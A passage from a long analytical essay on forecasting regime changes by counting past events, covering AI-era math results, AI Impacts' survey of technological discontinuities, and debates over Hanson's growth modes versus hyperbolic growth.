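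The October release makes that hard to believe. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time, according to Leech and colleagues, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If the failures took as long as the successes, the whole effort took about 12,000 hours, or six working years, for some 234 full solutions. A model may do far more work in an hour than a mathematician does, but then the forecaster needs a way to convert one kind of hour into the other, and no count of past conjectures provides it. Measuring effort in computing power works no better, since mathematicians solved nearly all the earlier problems with little of it.

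### What the old count could say about its own end

Suppose that mathematicians solve problems at a rate λ until the regime ends, and that it has a chance c per year of ending. The probability of seeing S solutions in T years, with the regime still in place, is

[(λT)^S e^(−λT)/S!] × e^(−cT)

The number of solutions, S, appears only in the first factor, and c appears only in the second. If λ and c are independent in the forecaster's prior, they remain independent in the posterior, so S does not affect the estimate of c. Adding more conjectures to the list makes the estimate of λ more precise but not the estimate of c. A forecaster in 2025 would have been equally uncertain about when the old pace would end after seeing 3, 31 or 300 solutions.

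The length of the record carries some information about c, but with no events to count, the whole estimate comes from the virtual success. With a 34-year window, the rule gives the regime a 1.4% chance of ending within six months. If the window opens in 1850, when Hisano and Sornette's growth curves begin, the chance is 0.3%, and neither figure takes account of what the mathematicians did in those years.

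A small c can still change the forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 had accepted the 1.4% and somehow known that the new regime would bring 32 solutions in half a year. The expected number of solutions for the next six months would have been 0.9, about twice the constant-rate figure, with half of it coming from the unlikely case of a regime change. The most probable number would still have been zero. In reality, nobody could have estimated the new rate from the old record.

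There were warning signs, but the count did not include them. As djbinder recalls, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in mid-2025. The Erdős database began to change that autumn. To use these signs, forecasters had to reason about what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

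Extrapolating from the new rate is no safer. If each of the 68 problems left in djbinder's top 100 has the same 32% chance of being solved in the next six months, about 22 more will be solved. That assumes the remaining problems are as easy as those already solved, which is doubtful, since the models presumably solved the easier ones first. It also assumes that the models stop improving. The first error would make the estimate too high and the second would make it too low, and six months of data aren't enough to tell which is larger.

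## Sudden jumps in technological performance

Sudden advances in technology are harder to count than proofs, which come with names and dates. Nearly every machine is a little better than the one before it, so someone has to decide how big an improvement must be to count. AI Impacts, the group that estimated the half-life of conjectures, looked for a base rate in the history of other technologies to estimate how likely AI is to improve abruptly, leaving people little time to prepare. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 fields, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives.

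AI Impacts counts a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, when a new record arrives at least ten years before the previous trend would have produced it. A jump of at least a hundred years counts as large. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the rules as they stood in December 2019. Researchers had previously used somewhat different methods, and the team spent part of 2019 making them consistent. The team therefore wrote down the definition before the final count but after seeing much of the data.

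### Measuring a jump

The size of a jump, in years, is

(new record − last record) ÷ (earlier rate of progress) − (years since the last record)

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses the George Washington Bridge to show how a jump can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest bridge span in the world grew from 577 to 1,850 feet, or 12.4 feet a year. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 3,501 feet, adding 1,651 feet to the record. That increase would have taken 133.6 years at the earlier rate. Subtracting the two years since the last record gives a jump of 132 years. The elapsed time is subtracted so that a long pause followed by catching up does not count as a jump.

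The size of a jump depends heavily on the "earlier rate" used to measure it. AI Impacts assumes that progress is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and a researcher judges where the current trend began. If spans had been growing by a constant percentage instead of a constant number of feet, the same bridge would be 54 years early and no longer a large jump. If the linear trend starts in 1430, with the 449-foot Chakzam Bridge, the later bridge is 586 years early.

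Including the bridge in the trend also raises the rate used to judge later bridges, to 27.8 feet a year. The Golden Gate Bridge, 699 feet longer and six years later, therefore counts as a jump of 19 years, rather than the 51 years it would have been at the rate before 1931. Each jump makes the next one harder to detect, whereas a Poisson process assumes that events are independent.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* lists eight jumps. Five still counted as jumps when the researchers tried other straight-line trends, and the overall total includes only those five.

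### What the count found

The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large (at least a hundred years). In many cases the earlier trend was so short or noisy that a record far from the best-guess line was not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump was a clear break from an established trend, which AI Impacts calls a "robust" jump. Of the 88 jumps, 20 were robust, including 14 large ones. This judgement excluded 68 jumps, more than the 49 excluded by raising the threshold from ten years to a hundred.

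Counting events instead of jumps gives smaller numbers, because one event can break several records. Columbus's second voyage, for example, produced the same 1,465-year jump in three trends: the speed of passengers, of messages and of military payloads across the Atlantic. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, and ten events produced all the large robust ones:

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
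|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
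| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) expects that more careful work might change one or two entries on this list, and would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

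### Four definitions, several base rates

The share of trends with at least one jump varies less than the number of jumps. Converting either into a yearly rate requires a count of trend-years, where one trend-year is one trend observed for one year.

| Event definition | Jumps | Trends with at least one | Jumps per trend-year, pooled | Jumps per year, averaged over trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) | 0.02% | 0.6% |
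| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 (39%) | 0.009% | 0.3% |
| At least 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 (42%) | 0.005% | 0.14% |
| At least 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 (32%) | 0.003% | 0.1% |

AI Impacts published the top figure in the pooled column and the bottom figure in the averaged column. The other figures are rough estimates made by scaling these two by the number of jumps.

The pooled rate is the total number of jumps divided by the total years of data across all trends. For all 88 jumps it is 0.02% a year, which implies about 440,000 trend-years. Most of those years come from one trend, the altitude record, whose data start around 350,000 BC. The averaged rate is the mean of the trends' individual rates, so a trend observed for fifty years counts as much as one observed since the Stone Age. For the large robust jumps, the two methods differ by a factor of about 30, while going from the loosest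 definition of a jump to the strictest changes the rate by a factor of six. Using the same 14 large robust jumps, a forecaster could defend either 0.3% (pooled) or 10% (averaged) as the chance of another in a given trend over the next century.

Large robust jumps occur at an average rate of 1.4% per new data point in a trend. Because this rate is measured per data point rather than per year, it does not depend on how many quiet millennia the record includes.

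The jumps counted under the loosest definition also fit a Poisson process badly. If the 88 jumps had occurred independently and at the same rate across all 38 trends, about four trends would have had none, but 18 had none. Sixteen trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, account for 73 of the 88. The 14 large robust jumps would be expected to occur in about 12 trends, and they did. But the robustness test may contribute to that agreement, since it tends to reject a jump that closely follows another. Grace excluded the Meidum pyramid, for instance, because the Pyramid of Djoser had just made it unclear what trend to expect.

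### Choosing the curve and the metric

The *Great Eastern* was a British passenger ship several times the size of anything else afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, whose cargo capacity grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. The *Great Eastern* had a capacity of 22,990 tons. It arrived 1,787 years early if the warship trend is extended as a straight line, 416 years early if it is extended as an exponential curve, and 11 years early if it is extended as a hyperbola.

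The hyperbola was chosen because one divided by the cube of tonnage fell in a nearly straight line. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve predicts infinitely large ships, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it, whatever its size. Measured against the same curve, all eleven jumps in the Royal Navy's tonnage record disappear. The curve fits the data well up to the 1860s, and a forecaster in 1857 would have had a respectable reason to use it. It then fails completely, since about forty years passed before anyone built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern*.

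In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere measured the ship's jump in length as 41 years, the time until another ship exceeded its length in 1899. Calculating this figure doesn't require fitting a trend curve, but nobody could have known it in 1858. Sempere's data on the fastest trip around the world show how much the size of a jump depends on the scale. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend in travel time, and 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts as equal progress.

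The number of sudden jumps in land speed records depends on whether the records are treated as following one trend or several. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* reports no jumps equal to more than ten years of progress if the trend is a single straight line through all the records, and four if the line may change slope.

A small change in the metric can have the same effect. The Eiffel Tower was 131 metres taller than the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. The record for the tallest structure ever built had risen by a little over a centimetre a year since 10,000 BC, which put the tower about 9,450 years ahead of the trend. The record for structures still standing had risen by 2.2 metres a year since 1874, which put it only 54 years ahead. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, a huge advance for a short message, but a ship was faster for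 anything over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

### Trends chosen because they looked sudden

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions by asking people on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes, and offering rewards. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that the rewards ran from $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers then picked metrics partly because they seemed likely to contain a jump and partly because data was easy to find. Metrics chosen this way will show jumps more often than technology in general.

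They did not try to correct for this. They describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, and say they wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and where these tend to occur. The bound isn't strict, because they studied only part of some trends' history and may have missed jumps. They also left out contrived metrics, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, since anyone can invent a metric that jumps.

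In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about them, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had "big" jumps. Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which would be 8% of the list, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

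This approach avoids one bias but may introduce another, because Sempere relied on personal judgement and suspected that this led to counting too many jumps. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the team had already measured eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and the team had found jumps in three, all large and robust. That roughly matches the guess of one third, though seven cases are too few to establish it.

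The yearly rate of big jumps depends on the start date. The average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years when counted from the first mention of each technology, which gives a rate of about 0.1% a year. For the 11 technologies other than printing, the average was 88 years when counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, which gives about 1% a year. But both averages omit the 38 technologies without a big jump, much as *New Scientist*'s forecast for P versus NP omitted unsolved problems. Sempere applies the 1% only to technologies that will eventually jump, and nobody can know in advance which ones will. Including the other 38 would lower the rate from 1% to between 0.10% and 0.16% a year if each had existed for between 150 and 270 years.

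### The argument over AI

Before the full count, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years and thought they were rare. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* put the default chance of a jump as "quite low" and found the arguments that AI would be different uncompelling, though not decisively so. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) By 2020 Grace had concluded that jumps were more common than AI Impacts had thought, "though still not that common". Grace had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but the team later found many in places where it hadn't been looking.

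Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump. One tracked the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other tracked errors in image recognition from 2010 to 2012. This is weak evidence that AI progress is unusually smooth, because if 53% of trends have jumps, two trends picked at random would both lack one 22% of the time.

Sempere started from a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump and raised it to about 30% for AI, partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been such a jump. Sempere called the adjustment unprincipled. Commenters replied that GPT-3 had continued an existing trend in how well language models predict text, and that its developers had simply spent more on a larger model. Another commenter answered that a model could follow that trend and still jump in its ability to reason or write code.

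One reply described a problem with the thresholds themselves. If a government had secretly spent a trillion dollars on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, that would have been a 10,000-fold increase. But AI developers were then increasing their computing power so fast that it would have amounted to slightly less than four years of progress, too little to count even as a small jump. A ten-year jump would have required an increase of more than ten billion times. A threshold that works for ships and bridges, which improved slowly, can hardly ever be met in a field that improves this fast, so the absence of jumps there is weak evidence about whether people will have time to react.

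One commenter objected more broadly that with enough hindsight and enough variables, someone can make almost any development look continuous. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Progress in large ships may have been gradual for European shipbuilders, but not for the Aztecs. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* accepts that people should be less confident in a sudden jump in AI, but argues that many of the original arguments for a jump also support fast, continuous progress.

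Some of the jumps in the table were the visible part of a continuous trend. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years before they could cross the Atlantic without stopping, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. A ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cover the distance, so the first one to cross was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that anyone could have predicted this by comparing rockets with planes, although earlier records for crossing the ocean showed no sign of it.

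A jump may or may not begin a regime change. The Pyramid of Djoser began a burst of building that lasted about a century, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. By contrast, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace counted sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a warning of faster progress to come.

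In mathematics in 2026, the rate of solutions clearly changed, but whether this counts as a sudden jump depends on how often progress is measured. Measured as one six-month step, the 32 solutions on djbinder's list are a jump of at least 34 years, well past AI Impacts' lower threshold. If the solutions had come evenly and someone had updated the count each month, each step would have been about six years ahead of the trend, assuming an earlier rate of 0.91 a year, the highest the old record allows. None of these steps would have reached the threshold.

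## Farming and industry as changes in the growth of the world economy

Farming and industry each seem to have permanently changed how fast the world economy grows. A new bridge, by contrast, can nearly double the record for length without changing the pace at which builders work. If farming and industry were two separate regime changes, a forecaster can count them to estimate the probability of a third in the next hundred years. The estimate is 0.015%, 2% or 29%, depending on when the count begins. Some researchers think there were no such regime changes to count.

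### Three growth modes

Most of these counts rely on a model built by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to two million years of world product, the total value of what people produce in a year.

Nobody measured world product until recently, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population. Because people lived close to subsistence for most of history, output grew about as fast as population. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which came from a single forty-year-old source. He substituted two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series has 54 data points, but only those two cover the time before 10,000 BC, which is more than 99% of the period.

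Hanson first tried a sum of exponentials, in which each term grows at its own constant rate and the faster terms overtake the slower ones. Four terms matched the data with an average error of 1.8%. Three of them looked like hunting, farming and industry. The fourth doubled every 58 years, dominated from 1730 to 1903 and had no obvious meaning. Hanson suspected that it served only to smooth the change from farming to industry, because in a plain sum a much faster term takes over abruptly.

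The second model lets each change be as sudden or as gradual as the data require. It combines an old term x and a new term y with a formula that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. As a increases, the result approaches the larger term and the switch becomes nearly instant, while as a falls towards zero the switch becomes ever slower. A high value means the new way of producing replaces the old one, and a low value means the two help each other. Hanson found a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land, and 0.094 for industry, which gave farmers better tools and took on the workers they no longer needed. Three terms were now enough, with an average error of 1.7% and the same number of free parameters as before.

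| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size, for comparison | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

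The last row looks odd because industry takes over only in 2020 and doubles output every 6.3 years, while the actual doubling time in the 1990s was about 15 years. In the fit, the twentieth century is the middle of a long transition towards growth of about 12% a year. Growth has not sped up in that way. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020).

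### The forecast of a fourth mode

Hanson treated the past changes as samples of what the next one might be like. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three past speed-ups gives a doubling time of one to two and a half weeks for the next mode. To estimate the date of the change, Hanson calculated when industry would have gone through as many doublings of world product as an earlier mode had doublings. Farming's 7.6 doublings gave 1976 and hunting's 8.9 gave 1996, both already past. The 16 doublings of brain size gave 2072.

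Counting only the doublings of a mode's own term while that term dominates gives later dates. The count for industry then starts in 2020, with a doubling every 6.3 years, and the three dates become 2067, 2075 and 2120. The four-term sum adds 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Of all ten dates, three had passed before Hanson wrote, five fall in the rest of this century and two come later. Hanson concluded that a very dramatic change was likely "within the next century", provided that faster growth is possible at all and that the next transition resembles the earlier ones.

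Hanson also checked what the models would have forecast from data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES model, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the changeover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time was almost the same, at 6.4 years. Hanson took this as a sign that the method estimates how fast a mode grows better than when it starts.

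A later post by Hanson, *Testing My Growth Model*, repeats the forecast that within a century or so the economy will change to doubling every month or faster. Hanson also looks for a test in archaeology. If farming came in as gradually as industry did, growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, and he cites a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with tools and objects typical of much later villages. A gradual start to farming is hard to reconcile with the original fit, in which farming began sharply and industry smoothly. One reader complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because most people will have died before anyone can check it.

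Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) draws a much milder forecast from the same three modes. It puts annual growth below 0.01% for stone-age economies, below 1% under farming and between 1% and 10% under industry. It extends the pattern to sustained double-digit growth, with AI as the most likely cause. At that pace the economy would double every few years rather than every few weeks.

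### A hundred years, counted in years

Suppose we ignore the growth rates and count only the two transitions. The time-invariant rule, with one virtual success, then gives three different answers for the next hundred years:

| Window opens | Length in years | Calculation | Chance of a new mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of hunting | 2,000,000 | 1 − (1 + 100/2,000,000)^−3 | 0.015% |
| Start of farming | 10,000 | 1 − (1 + 100/10,000)^−2 | 2.0% |
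| Start of industry | 250 | 1 − (1 + 100/250)^−1 | 29% |

The first row counts farming, industry and the virtual success, for a total of three. Treating the start of hunting as an event gives the same answer, because the window is then anchored at that event, which is left out of the count. In the second row, the window starts at farming, so only industry and the virtual success count. In the third row, the window starts at industry, so only the virtual success counts. This gives Lindy's law and a median wait of 250 years.

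The highest answer is about 1,900 times the lowest, even though all the answers are based on the same events and dates. Using Hanson's date of 4856 BC for the start of farming makes much less difference, raising the middle answer to 2.8%.

We can at least test whether the rate was constant within each window. If it was constant over the longest window, the two transitions were equally likely to fall anywhere in its two million years. The chance that both would fall in the last 10,000 years is 1 in 40,000, so this window fits a constant rate very poorly. The farming window fits better but still not well, because industry arrived in its last 2.5%. The shortest window can't fail this test because its only event is the one that opens it. Its estimate of 29% is the most relevant to the present economy but rests on the least evidence.

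### Counted in doublings

Hunting lasted about 290 times as long as farming in years, but in doublings of world product hunting lasted 8.9 and farming 7.6. Hanson measured exposure in doublings because the past waits are similar on that measure. Counting doublings may also make sense because a new mode might need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology, and the economy gets there by growing, however many years that takes.

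Ege Erdil, who helped to devise the time-invariant rule, turned this idea into probabilities in 2022. In Erdil's model each mode lasts for a random number of doublings, drawn from an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. This is a Poisson process with doublings in place of years. Erdil used the scale-invariant prior, without a virtual success, and three pieces of data: hunting ended after 8.9 doublings, farming ended after 7.5, and industry had lasted for about 10 without ending. That makes two endings in 26.4 doublings, so

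P(no new mode in the next d doublings) = (1 + d/26.4)^−2

This is the same calculation that Sevilla and Erdil made for three earthquakes in Chile. If output doubles every 20 years, the next century contains five doublings and the chance of a new mode is 29%. This matches the figure anchored on industry only by coincidence. Adding a virtual success would raise the chance to 41%.

The estimate depends on the shape of the distribution as much as on the prior. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows some modes to last far longer than others, and got about 10% for the century from the same data. Erdil preferred the exponential because the Pareto gives real weight to a single mode lasting thousands of doublings, and an economy that large is probably physically impossible.

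Erdil used the result to argue against people who expected AI to transform the economy soon. The formula gives a 14% chance of a new mode within two doublings, or about 40 years. Raising that to 50% would require evidence about six times as likely to appear if the change were that close as if it were not. In 2022, Erdil thought that progress in AI fell far short of this, but gave AI a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition did come within a century or so. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are the kind of evidence that could be strong enough, but a forecast based only on counting growth modes can't take them into account.

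The two completed waits may also be too similar to fit an exponential distribution, under which two waits would be as close together as 8.9 and 7.6 doublings only about 8% of the time. The similarity may be luck. But if a mode reliably ends after eight or nine doublings, the present one is overdue, as Hanson's dates of 1976 and 1996 imply.

The past also looks regular when measured in total output instead of doublings. Hanson mentions a version of the theory in which the number of attempts to find a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. Exposure would then be total output, which we can express as the number of people it could support at subsistence for a year. With Hanson's growth rates, hunting produced about 1.5 trillion person-years of subsistence before farming took over, and farming produced about 1.2 trillion before industry did. These totals are nearly as close to each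 other as the waits in doublings.

The forecast is very different, though. Everything produced since industry began comes to roughly 30 years of output at today's rate, so the next hundred years will contain at least three times as much output as the last 250. The one-event rule then gives a new mode a 77% chance if the economy stops growing, and 97% if it keeps doubling every 19 years. But the industrial era has already produced more than five trillion person-years. If a new mode arrived once every 1.4 trillion on average, the chance of waiting this long would be about 2%. Total output therefore nearly fails this test, while doublings pass it. This is only a weak reason to prefer doublings, because there are just two completed waits.

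A reader of Erdil's work raised a more basic objection. Calling the two transitions "phases" suggests that one mechanism produced both, when they may have had as little in common as any two important events. Erdil agreed that two cases cannot establish a mechanism, but answered that expecting present growth to continue is also a model, with no better claim to be the default. (Tom Davidson counts the same two transitions for a forecast of AI, and other authors have drawn up much longer lists of revolutions.)

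### One curve instead of three

The rival view is that growth has been speeding up all along and that farming and industry are stretches of a single curve. In its simplest form the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, Y:

(dY/dt)/Y = s Y^B

With B = 0 the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. With any B above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and solving the equation gives

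Y(t) = [sB(t* − t)]^(−1/B)

This is hyperbolic growth. As t approaches t*, the bracket shrinks to zero and output goes to infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They probably chose the day as a joke. That date has now passed, and population had stopped following the curve long before it. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

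The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the curve in 1993. More people have more ideas, so technology advances faster in a larger population. As long as people live near subsistence, better technology feeds more people, and the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population itself, which means B = 1. Kremer also compared regions that had long been cut off from one another and found that those with more people at the start had made more technological progress. In this theory, farming and industry need no separate cause. The theory also suggests that growth has slowed because rising incomes stopped leading people to have more children, so better technology no longer sped up population growth.

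Roodman added random shocks to the curve, so that plagues, wars and lucky inventions alter the later path, and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC. The best fit has B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. When Roodman plotted the data with a suitably stretched time axis, the agricultural and industrial revolutions looked like "gentle ripples". Hanson had also tried a hyperbola but rejected it because it missed the data by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. However, Hanson's curve had no random shocks and had to cover two million years.

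Counting breaks from trend now gives zero events, and twelve thousand years without a break imply a 0.8% chance of one in the next hundred years. But the curve, continued from 2019, reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman calls infinity impossible, and supporters of the curve expect growth to accelerate until some physical limit stops it. People who count no regime changes can therefore expect the fastest growth soonest, because they think the existing regime already leads to it.

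If AI could do people's work, including having ideas, output could again buy more researchers without anyone having more children. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* assessed that mechanism in 2021. It defined explosive growth as 30% a year and judged such growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

Roodman also tested the curve against history by fitting the model only to data up to 1700 and comparing its predictions for 1820 with actual output, which fell at the 95th percentile. He then refitted the model with each new data point, and output in 1870 and 1913 also fell above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, three such results in a row would occur somewhere among the 14 dates tested only about 1% of the time. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth did break with the past. Output at all four dates since 1990 fell at low percentiles,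 because growth had been slower and steadier than the model predicted. Even the best-known version of the single curve therefore seems to need industry added as a separate event, and perhaps a slowdown as a second.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) combines the two views. In this account, population at first grew exponentially, multiplying by e (about 2.7) every 2,080 years, then gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Yakovenko attributes the change to hyperbolic growth to the use of fossil fuels and expects population to peak around 2030, close to the year in which the fitted curve would reach infinity. The next regime change would then be a slowdown. A count of past accelerations does not imply that the next regime change will be another acceleration, unless the forecaster defines regime changes as accelerations.

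### How much the early data can bear

Both sides rely on population figures that may be little better than guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined newer archaeological series, including some based on radiocarbon dates, and found almost no sign of a long hyperbolic trend before industrialization. A single rise in the growth rate, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, fitted at least as well. He concluded that we know very little about growth before then.

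In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted the central point about the data. The evidence that growth sped up between farming and industry depends heavily on the population in AD 1. If population grew fivefold from then until 1700, growth at the same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower before AD 1. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 100, which is believable, and the evidence of acceleration disappears.

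Christiano did not think this favoured separate modes. Discarding the doubtful centuries removes some evidence for continuous acceleration, but also one of the main pieces of evidence against it, since growth in that period was slower than the hyperbolic curve implies. After 1500, when the figures are better, growth clearly accelerated, and three plain exponentials fit it very badly. Three exponentials also have more adjustable parameters than the hyperbolic curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. Christiano suspected that people take the three-exponential model seriously mainly because they have learned to think of history as containing two revolutions.

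Garfinkel also argued that foraging, farming and industrial societies differ so much that different growth rates are plausible even without reliable statistics. Foragers could accumulate little capital, farmers depended on muscle, wood and wind, and industrial societies burn coal and pay people to do research. Christiano found this persuasive for farming but less so for industry. If the differences appeared one by one, growth would have risen smoothly, so a long list of them needs some explanation of why they all appeared together.

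Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed partly about what would refute the hyperbola. Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population before 1700 and estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes both exponential growth (B = 0) and values nearly as high as Roodman's 0.55. Roodman pointed out that any B above zero still leads to infinity in finite time, so rejecting Kremer's value doesn't rule out accelerating growth. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to acceleration.

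Christiano and Erdil had a similar argument in 2022, which partly changed Erdil's mind. Erdil first called the hyperbolic model obviously wrong. He said it could not explain why income per person had grown at a roughly constant rate in Britain and the United States for two centuries, or why industry started in Britain and the Netherlands and not in China or India, which had far more people. Christiano answered that British growth had not been constant. Income per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew more than twice as fast in the second century as in the first.

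Christiano then asked when Britain's transition was supposed to have happened. British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. At 0.6% a year, an economy doubles in little more than a century, whereas other farming societies took over a thousand years to double. This raises the question of whether the new phase had already begun by 1476. Erdil had placed its start in the first half of the seventeenth century, partly because income per person turned sharply then. Total output showed no such turn. After looking at it, Erdil thought the Civil War might have caused the turn in income per person, and accepted that a smoother model fitted the British figures better.

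Erdil still would not trust a hyperbola to forecast sudden change, and proposed a test to compare the models. The test is whether world output, having just doubled over some period, will grow more than eightfold over the next period of the same length. Erdil counted two such cases, around the two transitions. Christiano allowed at most one, and that one depended on guesses about early populations. Although the test defines an event precisely, they still disagreed about whether S was 1 or 2.

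### Dating the break in England

England has some of the best records for answering Christiano's question. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated productivity there from 1250 to 1870, meaning how much the country could produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital. They could not rely on wages alone, because wages rose without any improvement in technology after the Black Death killed much of the population and made workers scarce.

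Their simplest model shows how they separated the two effects. If w is the logarithm of the real wage, l that of the number of workers and a that of productivity, then

w = constant + a − αl

where α measures how far wages fall as workers become more numerous on a fixed amount of land. The plague changed population suddenly for reasons unrelated to productivity, so the change in wages between the 1340s and 1360s reveals α, which they put at 0.70. Any later change in wages that population cannot account for must then come from productivity. By 1630 England had almost the same population and wages as in 1300, so productivity had hardly moved in between. After that both rose together.

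In the full model, productivity did not grow before 1600. It grew by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The date of the first break was estimated from the data, and 1600 was the most likely decade, but the simple model gives a 27% chance that the break came in 1680 or later.

Bouscasse and colleagues assumed a second break in 1810, because of the Industrial Revolution, rather than estimating its date. The size of the break depends on how they treat land. In their simplest model, productivity growth rises from 4% to 19% a decade. Adding capital changes this to 3% and 16%. In their preferred version, steam power makes land less important after 1760, and productivity growth rises only from 2% to 5%. The economy grew just as fast in all three versions, but in the last one they attribute much of the growth to escaping the shortage of land. A forecaster counting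 jumps in productivity would therefore see a large event in 1810 under the first model and a modest one under the third.

If industry is one event and only its date is in doubt, a window starting in 1600 is 426 years long, and the chance of another regime change in the next century is 100/526, or 19%. A window starting in 1810 gives 100/316, or 32%. The choice of date matters, but far less than the choice of whether to start with hunting, farming or industry. Counting 1600 and 1810 as separate breaks, with the window starting in 1600, gives 34%, more than either gives alone.

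### Breaks when growth is additive

Whether a forecaster sees a break also depends on what they count as steady growth. Hanson's modes are exponential, so growth within a mode multiplies output by the same factor each year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that productivity instead rises by the same amount each year. If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but 1.25% once productivity had doubled, after 40 years.

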